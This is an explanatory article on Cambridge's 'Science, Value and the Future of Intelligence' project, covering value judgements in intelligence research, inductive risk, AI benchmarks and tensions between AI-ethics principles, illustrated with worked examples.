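# The "Science, Value and the Future of Intelligence" project at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

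## What was the project, and what did it ask?

"Science, Value, and the Future of Intelligence" was a philosophy of science project at the University of Cambridge, and one of the initial projects of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), the university's research centre on artificial intelligence, which opened in October 2016. The project studied the science of intelligence, meaning research that defines, measures, explains or builds intelligence in humans, other animals or machines. It asked what value judgements that research involves and what scientists ought to do about them. Anna Alexandrova and Stephen John, who both taught in Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, led the project until March 2020.

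The project's title is easy to confuse with those of two neighbouring projects. CFI's *Completed Projects* describes "The Value Alignment Problem" as a search for ways to stop AI systems from acting against human values. According to the Department of History and Philosophy of Science, "Kinds of Intelligence" explored what intelligence is by studying machines, humans and other animals. Alexandrova and John's project studied the researchers themselves and the values involved in choosing a topic, a method or the wording they use with the public.

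### The centre and the people

The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave CFI a £10 million grant. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's future, announced the grant in December 2015. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), the proposal was developed at CSER and at CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the humanities and social sciences, and the new centre would study AI in both the short and the long term. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and CFI's academic director, says the grant was for ten years. His article for a philosophy of science newsletter, also titled *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, adds that most of CFI's projects had an academic leader and at least one postdoctoral researcher.

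The physicist Stephen Hawking spoke at CFI's launch on 19 October 2016. The University of Cambridge's press release for that evening, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, announced seven opening projects for a first phase of three years and named four of them, starting with "Science, value and the future of intelligence". Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* listed six projects from the centre's new website, again with this one first. Together the two lists contain exactly seven titles, so they probably cover the whole opening programme. The other six are "The Value Alignment Problem", "Kinds of Intelligence", and projects on trust and transparency, how to regulate autonomous weapons, policy for responsible innovation, and AI systems as agents and persons.

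Price directed the centre from its launch until October 2021, but he led a different opening project. A January 2017 CFI job advertisement, *Research Associate in the study of AI*, names him as leader of "Agents and Persons", whose questions included whether some AI systems would be persons with interests and rights of their own. His writings on AI are therefore evidence of the centre's outlook, but only weak evidence of what Alexandrova and John thought.

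Their researcher was Rune Nyrup, a philosopher of science who had written his doctorate at Durham University on how scientists generate hypotheses and decide which ones to pursue. *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to a national assessment of research, dates his employment from 1 April 2017. By September of that year he was organising workshops with both leaders. His profile on CFI's website, *Rune Nyrup*, describes him as a Senior Research Fellow on the project. Nyrup's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) dates that rank to 2020–23, so CFI seems to have still counted him as part of the project after the two leaders' terms ended.

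In October 2016 Business Insider reported that CFI was also looking for PhD students to work on the "study of values and intelligence". That phrase fits this project better than any other on the opening list, although the article does not connect the two. It is unclear who, if anyone, got the places. CFI's project page names only Alexandrova, John and Nyrup, and the department's list of PhD students for 2017–18 does not include their funders.

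### What the project set out to do

In its two-paragraph description of the project, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence starts from what philosophers of science call the "social turn", a move away from treating science purely as a body of theories and towards treating it as something people do together, with funders, institutions and consequences. On this view, science is not separate from ethics and politics. The project aimed to apply this view to the science of intelligence and reach conclusions about what this science should study, what methods it should use, and how researchers should communicate its dangers and promise to the public.

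These are practical questions. A funder who can pay for only one test must choose between one that predicts children's school results and one that detects early dementia. An AI laboratory can measure its system by exam scores or by how well it helps a person who is bad at exams. A researcher who thinks a technology has a small chance of causing a catastrophe must decide whether to say so in public, and how forcefully.

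The description calls the value presuppositions of science both a blessing and a curse. They are a blessing when they hold research to ideals of justice, welfare and equality, as with the widely accepted rule that psychologists may not experiment on people without their consent. But when values are hidden in theories and methods, readers mistake moral or political opinions for findings. CFI says these values end up "piggy-backing on the authority of science", make oppression and marginalisation look normal, and stir up controversy where there isn't any. Suppose a psychologist builds an intelligence test out of skills that only expensive schools teach, then reports that poor children are less intelligent. Newspapers print the scores without mentioning that the test was built on an opinion about which skills matter.

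Since some values do good and others do harm, scientists can't exclude them all or accept them all. Someone has to tell the good influences from the bad. The description calls this "hard, but doable" but offers no test for doing it. It emphasizes hidden values, but openness alone can't make a value acceptable, since a eugenicist's aims would still be objectionable if he stated them on the first page.

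The description ends with the long-term future. According to the text, anyone who wants to judge a project on its dangers and promises to humanity needs clarity about "what constitutes harm or benefit" and about how to combine competing values. At CFI's launch, Hawking said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. His hopes included an end to disease and poverty, and the dangers he named included autonomous weapons and new ways for the few to oppress the many. But one system could bring both benefit and harm, for example by ending poverty while leaving a handful of people in permanent control of everyone else. A good forecaster might estimate how likely that outcome is, but ranking it against a poorer and freer world would also require a view about what freedom is worth, which forecasting skill can't provide.

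Price (2016) was worried about the same gap. *We need the best of human intelligence* uses a comparison from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, in which humanity sets off into space in a fleet of giant ships. The passengers need safe ships and enough food, but they also need to know where they are going. Price wrote that "we are still largely ignorant" about which possible futures are better or worse. He was describing the task of the whole field. The project's more modest description calls for an account of harm and benefit without proposing one.

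CFI later published nearly the same text under a second title, *Science of Intelligence and its Values*, and its archive lists the two as separate completed projects. They look like one project under two names. CFI's profile of Nyrup places him on the first in its biography and shows the second in its list of his projects, and the two descriptions share most of their wording, including the whole sentence about harm and benefit to humanity. The differences are small:

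| | "Science, Value, and the Future of Intelligence" | "Science of Intelligence and its Values" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A sentence on examining "conceptions of value" in the science of intelligence | Starts directly with the social turn |
| Ideals that values can serve | Justice, welfare, equality | Justice, wellbeing, equality |
| Where telling blessings from curses matters most | In the science of intelligence, "artificial and otherwise" | "Arguably" within AI |
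| Conclusions | The project "aims to yield" them | The project "works toward" them |

The only substantive change is in the third row. The first version claims special importance for the whole science of intelligence, while the second claims it, more cautiously, for AI in particular. The new title also drops the word "future", which was an odd fit for a text mostly about how scientists work now.

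### The value-free ideal and the risk of error

All of this conflicts with the value-free ideal, the common view that ethical and political values should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a scientific claim. The ideal excludes values only from this step, so its defenders can agree that values guide the choice of topics, forbid cruel experiments and settle what governments do with the results.

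There are good reasons to want science to be free of moral and political values. Hoping that a drug works does not make it work. People who disagree about politics can still rely on the same findings if politics did not influence them. Scientists are also unelected, so it is fair to ask why their morals should shape what everyone else accepts as fact.

Of the project's three questions, the one about what to study hardly challenges the ideal. The questions about methods and communication challenge it more, because a choice of method can determine how much evidence counts as enough, and a scientist who speaks to the public has to decide when a result is firm enough to announce.

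Some of those choices are value-laden decisions, meaning that they could reasonably have gone otherwise and that the options differ in their effects on things people care about. Choosing blue or green for a chart is usually not value-laden, because the color doesn't affect anything people care about, and neither is a sum in a drug-dose calculation, which matters a great deal but has only one right answer. Motives don't determine whether a decision is value-laden. A programmer who leaves a cut-off at the software's default setting without thinking about it has still made a value-laden decision if another setting would have been reasonable and would have treated people differently.

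The best-known argument against the value-free ideal starts from inductive risk, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from evidence. Evidence almost never proves a claim outright, so a scientist may accept a false claim or reject a true one. These errors harm different people or interests, and guarding against one usually makes the other more likely.

An invented case shows how this works. A clinic screens 1,000 people for a disease, and 100 of them are ill. The test gives each person a score, and the clinic has to pick the score above which it calls someone back. It has two candidate thresholds:

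| | Ill people found | Ill people missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold A | 90 | 10 | 180 | 190 |
| Threshold B | 70 | 30 | 45 | 75 |

A catches 20 more ill people than B does. The price is 135 more false alarms, each of them a healthy person who gets a frightening letter and a follow-up examination. Now let *M* stand for the harm of one missed case and *F* for the harm of one false alarm. The total harm under A is 10*M* + 180*F*, and under B it is 30*M* + 45*F*. A does less harm when

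20*M* > 135*F*, that is, when *M* > 6.75*F*.

So A is the better threshold only if a missed case is worse than 6.75 false alarms. If the disease is a cancer that kills unless doctors treat it early, a missed case could easily be 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as one unit of harm, A would then cause 680 units and B 1,545. If the disease usually clears up by itself and the follow-up is a painful biopsy, the ratio might be 3, and B would be better, with 135 units against A's 210.

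The screening data provide every number in the table but don't determine the ratio. More research would help somewhat, since it could establish how many of the missed patients die and how many biopsies lead to complications. But somebody still has to weigh deaths against complications and weeks of fear, and that is a moral judgement. It is also a judgement about fairness, because the extra misses under B harm people who are ill, while the extra false alarms under A harm people who are healthy.

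Choosing the more accurate threshold still involves a value judgement, because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. It would favour B, which is right about 925 people in 1,000, over A, which is right about only 810. This sets the ratio at 1, which is as much a value judgement as setting it at 50, and a poor one for a deadly disease.

Defenders of the value-free ideal have a better reply, which is that the scientist should just publish both rows of the table and let patients or the health service pick a threshold, so that the value judgement is theirs. This works quite well for this example, and it is a good reason to report results in full instead of only "positive" or "negative". It works less well for decisions made earlier in the research. To fill in the table, somebody had to decide what to do with blurred scans, when the sample was large enough, and whether to trust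 a laboratory whose results looked odd. Each decision could have been wrong in two directions, harming different people. A scientist can pass some of these decisions on to the public along with the uncertainty, but hardly all of them, since a health minister can't take over reading several hundred blurred scans.

The argument shows that values can help settle how much evidence is enough, but its supporters should accept that it doesn't show values are evidence. A doctor who dreads missing a cancer has a reason to call the patient back on a weaker sign, but the dread is no reason to think the patient more likely to have cancer.

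The example also depends on the assumption that everyone agrees who the 100 ill people are, which is reasonable for many diseases. But researchers studying intelligence have to decide what the word covers before they can count anything, and better thresholds won't help them if the definition itself contains a value judgement.

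## How can research on intelligence contain value judgements?

Alexandrova's most detailed answer concerns the science of well-being rather than intelligence. Psychologists and economists measure well-being, although people disagree about what makes a life go well. *Can the science of well-being be objective?* calls many of their findings mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement, which can be moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for a person).

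One of Alexandrova's examples is the claim that people with long commutes have lower well-being. A psychologist can test this with a survey, but must first decide what to ask. Some researchers take well-being to be a surplus of pleasant over unpleasant emotions. Others take it to be satisfaction with one's life, or flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. The choice can change the result. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. A government that asks whether economic growth makes its citizens better off could therefore get opposite answers depending on the measure, and it couldn't decide which measure to use by surveying more people.

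This problem is separate from inductive risk. Even if the evidence were perfect, the claim about commuting would still depend on what well-being is.

The article is part of Alexandrova's own research on well-being, not the CFI project, although a footnote credits conversations with John for the article's list of the other ways values enter science.

### Why not remove the value judgement?

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could estimate how far something has the features an ideal calls for without endorsing the ideal. A researcher studying well-being, for example, can state a finding as a conditional, such as "If well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes lower it." Someone who thinks well-being is something else can still accept this statement.

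Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose what comes after the "if". Scientists could adopt the view of the community they study, but its members disagree, and any rule for settling their disagreement is itself a value judgement. They could study every view, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or voters, but value judgements keep coming up during the research, for instance when a psychologist has to say which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. She also thinks scientists learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions.

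These are good reasons to doubt that Nagel's method makes the research as a whole value-free, but weaker reasons against writing the conclusion as a conditional. Alexandrova herself wants scientists to state their assumptions, and a sentence in the methods section that begins "In this study we assume that well-being consists in" makes the conclusion conditional in much the same way as Nagel's "if".

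She worries about two dangers in particular. Scientists may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they hold one. She reports that a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Her procedure against these dangers has three rules:

1. Find the value judgements in the methods and measures, and state them.
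2. Check whether the finding holds on every major view of the disputed concept. If it does, the disagreement doesn't matter for this finding.
3. If it doesn't, let the relevant parties deliberate about which measure to use. For well-being, these are scholars of the subject, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use the results, and a representative sample of the people affected.

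Her model for the third rule is the UK Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 whether its proposed measures of national well-being were complete. It settled on a mix that included happiness, life satisfaction, life expectancy and education.

A measure that survives this process is objective in a procedural sense, meaning people have reason to trust how the scientists arrived at it. In a shorter essay, *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova writes that the science's legitimacy "does not depend on getting well-being 'right'". This is the easiest part of her account to attack, because a fair and open meeting can still choose a bad measure, and that measure may harm the people who said least. Alexandrova admits that such deliberations are expensive and may not work, and leaves open whether they are worth the cost.

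### Does "intelligence" fit?

Alexandrova's examples in the article include health, freedom, unemployment and child development, but not intelligence. An invented example is the claim "Poor sleep lowers intelligence", made by a researcher who tests people on arithmetic, vocabulary and visual puzzles. The claim is clearly empirical. Whether it is also mixed depends on why the researcher chose those tests and left out calming an angry customer or finding the way home through a forest. If she chose them because she thinks these abilities matter more, her definition of intelligence contains a value judgement.

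Some psychologists think they can avoid value judgements by defining intelligence statistically. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and statisticians can estimate a hidden factor, called *g*, that accounts for the overlap. On this view, intelligence is just *g*. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) reply in *Making Intelligence* that *g* covers only the most general level of ability and doesn't determine which narrower abilities, such as working memory, researchers should distinguish. They also quote the psychologist Ian Deary, who reports long-standing worries that *g* may vary with the set of tests. Whether it does is an empirical question. If every broad set of tests gave the same *g*, the choice of tests would matter little, and the claim about sleep would satisfy Alexandrova's second rule.

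Intelligence also differs from well-being in that it need not benefit anyone, as when a skilled torturer is highly intelligent. Well-being is by definition good for the person who has it, so a measure of something worthless to people would be measuring the wrong thing. The value judgement in "intelligence" is mostly about which abilities deserve the name and how much each should count. Claims about intelligence are therefore mixed when researchers select or weight abilities by their importance, as they often do, but a claim about how many digits people can repeat from memory is hardly mixed at all.

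An invented comparison of two AI systems shows how much the weights can matter. System A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in social reasoning, while system B scores 65 and 80. Let *w* be the weight given to mathematics and 1 − *w* the weight given to social reasoning. A's total is 90*w* + 50(1 − *w*), or 50 + 40*w*, and B's is 80 − 15*w*.

| Weight on mathematics | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
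| 30% | 62 | 75.5 | B |
| 50% | 70 | 72.5 | B |
| 70% | 78 | 69.5 | A |

The totals are equal when 55*w* = 30, or when *w* is about 55%. The scores don't determine whether *w* should be above or below that point. A company that needs its proofs checked has a reason to set it higher, while one that needs its customers' complaints answered has a reason to set it lower.

Equal weights are no more neutral here than counting every error equally was in the screening example. B wins at 50% because its 30-point lead in social reasoning is bigger than A's 25-point lead in mathematics. If the examiners swapped some easy mathematics questions for hard ones and B's mathematics score fell to 55, A would win 70 to 67.5, still with equal weights, although neither system had changed. But a system C with 95 in mathematics and 85 in social reasoning would beat both at every weight. People who disagree completely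 about what matters could still agree that C is the best of the three on these tests.

### A map instead of a ranking

A researcher who doesn't want to defend a set of weights can choose not to add up the scores. Alexandrova, Price and the CFI philosopher Stephen Cave were among sixteen co-authors who proposed doing this on a large scale. *Mapping Intelligence* (Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned "atlas of intelligence", a shared collection of maps on which users could compare humans, other animals, AI systems, and groups or combinations of these.

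The atlas would need an inventory of the things to compare, a catalogue of behavioural tests and a store of results. The tests are a serious obstacle because few work across species, let alone for machines as well. Bhatnagar and colleagues also found no existing map that was both broad and well supported. Charts that covered every kind of mind were mostly guesswork, and one that used real data compared only children, chimpanzees and orangutans.

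The researchers wanted the dimensions of the maps to be independent of any particular theory, but they granted that every measurement rests on some assumptions and asked for these to be as explicit as possible. Many of the other choices depend on what a map is for. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared animals and computers by processing speed and memory, which helps in forecasting when hardware will match the brain but is little use for finding out whether chimpanzees are better at physical or social problems.

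Researchers make a value judgement when they choose how to measure intelligence. AI researchers often report video game scores as a percentage of human performance, which lets them average results across many different games. Bhatnagar and colleagues compare this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, because it measures everything else against humans. It can also hide large differences. In 2018 AI could play most video games better than people but needed vastly more training data, so it would have beaten humans on final scores but lost on how much practice it needed. Final scores are the right measure for someone who just wants a strong player, but the amount of practice matters more to someone who wants a robot that can learn its way around a new kitchen in an afternoon.

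All of this fits Alexandrova's account well, but the paper's main text never mentions mixed claims. Her name on the paper is evidence that she helped plan the atlas, but only weak evidence that she would extend her theory to intelligence.

### The history of the concept

The atlas was meant to replace a single ranking of minds with many maps. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) argues that the ranking has been so influential because people have used the concept of intelligence to justify power.

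Cave's history starts in ancient Greece. Plato made the radical proposal that philosophers should rule. Aristotle used differences in reasoning ability to defend the existing order, in which men ruled women and masters ruled slaves. For most of the next two thousand years, Cave says, the idea that reasoning ability justifies rule was far from dominant in Europe. Christians valued piety above cleverness, and kings claimed their thrones by birth or divine right.

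That began to change in the seventeenth century. Republicans who rejected hereditary rule wanted a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talent instead, and colonial powers needed a justification for conquest and slavery. Ranking races by mental ability provided one, since people whom Europeans judged unable to reason properly were supposedly unfit to govern themselves.

Scientists then measured skulls to find numerical support for the ranking, but by the middle of the nineteenth century the project had failed because the evidence did not fit. In 1869 Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* that mental ability is inherited and determines success in life. He later coined the word "eugenics" for the attempt to improve the human stock by breeding, and the eugenics movement made intelligence its main test of who should have children.

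The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to find children who needed special education, and did not intend it to rank people finely. American psychologists who supported eugenics turned it into a measure of innate ability. Lewis Terman published his expanded version in 1916, and during the First World War psychologists in his circle tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham used the army data in 1923 to rank "Nordic" people above southern Europeans and black Americans. Cave says that this work contributed to racial segregation and to stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews as Nazism was rising. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

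Cave then suggests five ways this past may still affect how people think about AI. They treat intelligence as the source of everything good in civilisation. They associate brilliance with white men, which keeps others out of the technology industry. They expect clever machines to master nature and solve climate change, when people may need to consume less. They worry more about lawyers losing their jobs than about the poor, whom automated systems are more likely to harm. And they fear that superintelligent machines will enslave humanity because they have absorbed the idea that the most intelligent should rule.

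The evidence for these claims is uneven. For the second, Cave cites an American study that found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields that prize brilliance. His explanation of why affluent white men warn most loudly about superintelligence is a hypothesis. Even if he is right about their motives, a superintelligent machine could still be dangerous.

The same objection applies to intelligence tests. Astronomy owes a good deal to astrologers, but nobody rejects star charts for that reason. If a test predicts how well people will learn a job, Terman's racism doesn't make the prediction false. Cave agrees that the history doesn't discredit psychometrics as a whole, and he takes no side on whether the science of general intelligence is sound.

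The best reply is that the history of how tests have been used can affect the evidence about them. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, describe how using a test can make its predictions come true. Suppose a school gives its best teachers to the children with the highest scores. Ten years later those children have better jobs, and the test looks like an excellent predictor, but some of its success is due to the teachers. Someone who knows how institutions have used the tests will know to check for this, for example by comparing schools that sort children by score with schools that don't. If the test predicts equally well in both, this particular worry goes away.

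### From IQ tests to AI benchmarks

AI developers use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare their systems. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that benchmarks contain the same kinds of value judgement as IQ tests, starting with the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding, averages the scores on eight tasks into one number. HELM, a later benchmark, includes detecting toxic language. Its designers openly chose its tasks and measures for their importance to society.

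SuperGLUE's designers may have just used the tasks that were available, but their choice can still be value-laden because a popular benchmark influences which abilities companies work on.

Designers also have to decide what success on a benchmark should predict. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that an IQ test can predict health, school results or careers well, and that researchers care about these because people value them. An AI developer likewise has to decide whether a good score should predict good performance in other languages, other countries or unfamiliar rooms, because it can't predict performance equally well in every setting.

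They also see a self-fulfilling effect in AI. Neural networks do well on popular benchmarks, so they attract money, software and researchers, which helps them do better still. Nobody knows how other methods would have done with the same investment. This is a fair point about uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that the other methods would have caught up.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li draw on work by the project's members. They cite Cave's history and use an article by Alexandrova and Mark Fabian about scientists who try to turn value-laden concepts into technical terms. They apply that article's point to *g*, extending it to intelligence, a step Alexandrova left open. But they draw mainly on Anderson, whom Alexandrova also cites, so not every similarity between their work and Alexandrova's is due to her influence. Cave thanks Nyrup for comments but doesn't cite Alexandrova.

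Definitions of artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, require the same choices. One common definition is a system that can do most economically valuable work. Such work includes a hired nurse's care for a sick parent but excludes the same care from a relative at home, because nobody pays for it.

Even people who agree to measure economic value can disagree about how to measure it. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks that select industries by their share of the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from the fields where they expect the most advanced AI to have the greatest impact, such as chip design, finance and biology. They deliberately leave out government and real estate. They state this choice openly, as Alexandrova's first rule requires, but a civil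 servant could reasonably want a different benchmark.

The leading AI models of late 2026 rank differently on different tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

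A high place on the index doesn't guarantee good work in an office. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published the next month, covered those two newer models and four others. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

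Different values explain only part of the gap between benchmark scores and real work. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. A score inflated in this way is misleading whatever the reader values. The choice of tasks also matters. On GDPx, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, so a company that wants a programmer could reasonably pick another model. A town council choosing a model would learn little from either test, because Epoch tested the work of a research group and GDPx leaves out government.

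## What did the project do on AI ethics, and what did the centre keep of it?

Hospitals and public services that have chosen an AI system still have to decide what to let it do. Most of the work Alexandrova, John and Nyrup did together at CFI was about these decisions, although CFI describes their project as a study of research on intelligence.

### The workshops

Nyrup's CV lists five workshops on AI or on values in science that he helped to organise in Cambridge between September 2017 and June 2019:

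| Date | Workshop | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2017 | Values and AI in Healthcare and Medicine | Nyrup, Alexandrova, John |
| December 2017 | Games, Values and AI | Nyrup, Henry Shevlin |
| 25 September 2018 | Values in Science: New Perspectives and Directions | Nyrup, Alexandrova, John |
| 26 September 2018 | Philosophy and the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision Making | Nyrup, Alexandrova, John |
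| June 2019 | Representing and Intervening: AI Ethics Meets Philosophy of Science | Nyrup, John |

The centre lists no events on its pages for the project, so the main evidence connecting the workshops to the project is the names of their organisers. Four of the workshops had at least one of the project's leaders as an organiser. Nyrup is the only link between the project and the workshop on games.

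According to a notice on a reading group's blog, *Workshop* (2017), the first event was meant to explore ethical and epistemic issues (questions about evidence and knowledge) in the medical use of AI and other algorithms. Nyrup had started work only five months earlier, so the project turned almost at once to algorithms in use.

The games workshop was probably the closest of the five to the science of intelligence. According to PhilEvents' *Games, Values and AI*, it looked at games as an inspiration, model, testbed or context for AI, and AI companies often use video games to test and show off their systems.

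In 2018 Nyrup, Alexandrova and John organised one day of talks on values in science and another on algorithms. On the first day, Wendy Parker was scheduled to speak on the values of people who use climate services and Rebecca Kukla on what maps let us know. On the second, Reuben Binns was to ask what political philosophy can teach people who want "fair" machine learning, David Danks was to compare bias in predictions with bias in their use, and Nyrup was to discuss explainable AI, techniques meant to show people why a system produced a given output. None of the five talk titles mentions defining or measuring intelligence. The title of the June 2019 workshop combines values in science and algorithms.

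### Why lists of principles are not enough

Meanwhile, companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing many lists of ethical principles for AI. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup, Alexandrova and Cave (2019) observed that the lists largely agreed that AI should serve the common good, harm nobody and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy. CFI's description of the project had ended by asking how to combine competing values, and this paper is the closest the project's members came to addressing that question together.

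Whittlestone and colleagues thought the lists were useful because they put ethics on the agenda and give lawmakers something to start from. But the agreement may be shallow. The groups may have read the same papers and built on one another's work, and people who all favour fairness have deep political disagreements about what it is. Nearly everyone can accept that AI should benefit humanity because the phrase commits them to almost nothing. A promise not to develop autonomous weapons limits what a company can do, but it applies to only one sector and many people reject it.

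Clear principles can also conflict. A House of Lords committee had written that nobody should deploy an AI system that substantially affects a person's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Some algorithms can diagnose medical conditions more accurately than doctors but may not be able to provide such an explanation. A hospital that followed the committee's rule could not use such software, and some patients might die as a result. Whittlestone and colleagues think that in some cases everyone involved would prefer the accurate diagnosis, even without an explanation.

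They warn that high-level principles can look like the outcome of a debate about AI when "they are simply postponing it".

### Two kinds of tension

The paper proposes looking for tensions instead, meaning any conflict between important values or goals in which it *appears* necessary to give up one to realise the other. In a strict trade-off, nobody can get more of one value without losing some of the other. A contingent tension exists only because of current technology or social arrangements.

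The conflict between accuracy and explanation may well depend on the technology available. Suppose one program finds 90 of every 100 tumours but can't explain its results, while another finds 80 and can. A hospital that insists on explanations will miss ten more tumours in every 100. If engineers then build a program that finds 92 and can explain its results, the hospital can have both accuracy and explanation without deciding which matters more.

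Some ideas of fairness strictly conflict. For example, software might predict which prisoners will reoffend in two groups of 100 each. In both groups, it flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of those it flags do reoffend.

| | Will reoffend | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 of 50, or 20% |
| Group 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 of 80, or 5% |

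The software treats the groups equally by the first two measures, but a harmless prisoner in group 1 is four times as likely to be flagged. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the software sometimes flags harmless people, the three percentages can't all match, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up. Better software can narrow the gap, but would close it completely only if it never flagged harmless people.

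Whittlestone and colleagues claim four benefits for studying tensions:

- It connects principles with cases. When the AI company Google DeepMind worked with London's Royal Free Hospital on diagnosing acute kidney injury earlier, that goal conflicted with the privacy of patients' data. Similar conflicts will come up elsewhere, and regulators can learn from comparing them.
- It brings out differences in values. People in more individualist cultures, for example, may give privacy more weight.
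- It shows where new solutions would help. Researchers who recognised that the best machine-learning systems were hard to interpret have tried to reduce that trade-off.
- It exposes gaps in knowledge, such as what it costs to protect privacy in machine learning or which trade-offs different groups of people would accept.

These are reasonable expectations, but only the third comes with an example of people doing something useful because they had recognised a tension.

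### The Nuffield roadmap

The same four people and Kanta Dihal also wrote a longer report for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust that funds social research. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 academic papers and held three workshops, each with at least twenty experts. They found that people used words like "bias" and "privacy" without agreeing on their meaning, paid too little attention to tensions, and knew too little about what the technology was doing or what different parts of the public thought of it. They singled out four tensions:

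1. **Accuracy and equal treatment.** An algorithm may predict reoffending more accurately overall while discriminating against groups for which there is little representative data.
2. **Personalisation and solidarity.** Tailored messages and offers help people find what they want, but treating everyone differently may weaken their sense of being fellow citizens.
3. **Better services and privacy.** Hospitals and schools can improve their services with large amounts of personal data, which people may not have meaningfully agreed to share.
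4. **Convenience and dignity.** Automation saves people from dull tasks, but they may also lose skills and practices that give their lives meaning.

The authors expected there to be more, and suggested looking for technologies that benefit one group at another's expense, or that help now but do damage later.

CFI lists the roadmap, *Ethical and Societal Implications of Algorithms, Data, and Artificial Intelligence*, under a separate project. According to the roadmap, the Nuffield Foundation commissioned it to inform the strategy of the Ada Lovelace Institute, then a new research institute on data and AI. Nuffield and the Leverhulme Trust both funded the tensions paper, so it doesn't belong wholly to Alexandrova and John's project. Alexandrova and Nyrup co-wrote both works, and John gave input on the roadmap.

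### Who settles a tension?

Identifying a tension does not resolve it. A hospital manager who has read all this knows that accuracy can conflict with explanation, but still doesn't know which program to buy.

Whittlestone and colleagues say that how to settle a tension depends on its kind. If the trade-off is strict, society has to put one value first, through a political process in which many different groups have a say. Adding up costs and benefits can help but isn't enough, because "numbers often hide complex value judgements". If the tension is contingent, research may remove it. Until it does, people can use the technology now and accept the trade-off, or wait and go without the benefits. They point out that this choice is itself a tension between short-term and long-term interests.

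This usefully tells the manager whom to consult and what to find out, but not what to choose. It resembles Alexandrova's rule that the relevant parties should deliberate about disputed measures of well-being, and has the same weakness, since a fair discussion can end in a bad decision. It is also hard to know whether a tension is contingent before doing the research. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how far new technology or new rules could dissolve the present tensions. A company that wants to sell its product this year also has a reason to call every conflict temporary.

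The same difficulty arises in later work on military AI. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) start from the tensions paper's point that principles alone can't determine how they should be balanced against each other. They criticise US Department of Defense guidance for leaving conflicts between principles to practitioners who may lack the expertise to resolve them, and say guidance should specify how to prioritise principles in a concrete case. But they leave the priorities themselves to each defence organisation and the people it consults.

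They add a list of value-laden decisions in the guidance itself, including whom to involve, what auditors should check and how much to disclose. For instance, an organisation that measures compliance only with numbers is likely to get superficial compliance.

Brent Mittelstadt, who was listed as a speaker for the 2017 medical workshop, had a different worry. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compares AI development with medicine, where principles have had real influence. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a legal duty to do so. Their profession has spent centuries working out what a good doctor does, has tested ways of turning principles into practice, and can punish those who break the rules. AI developers mostly work for companies whose first duty is to shareholders, and most need no licence that could be taken away.

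Mittelstadt cites a study in which a professional code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of many studies found that codes affected unethical behaviour only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. Mittelstadt therefore proposes, among other measures, licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

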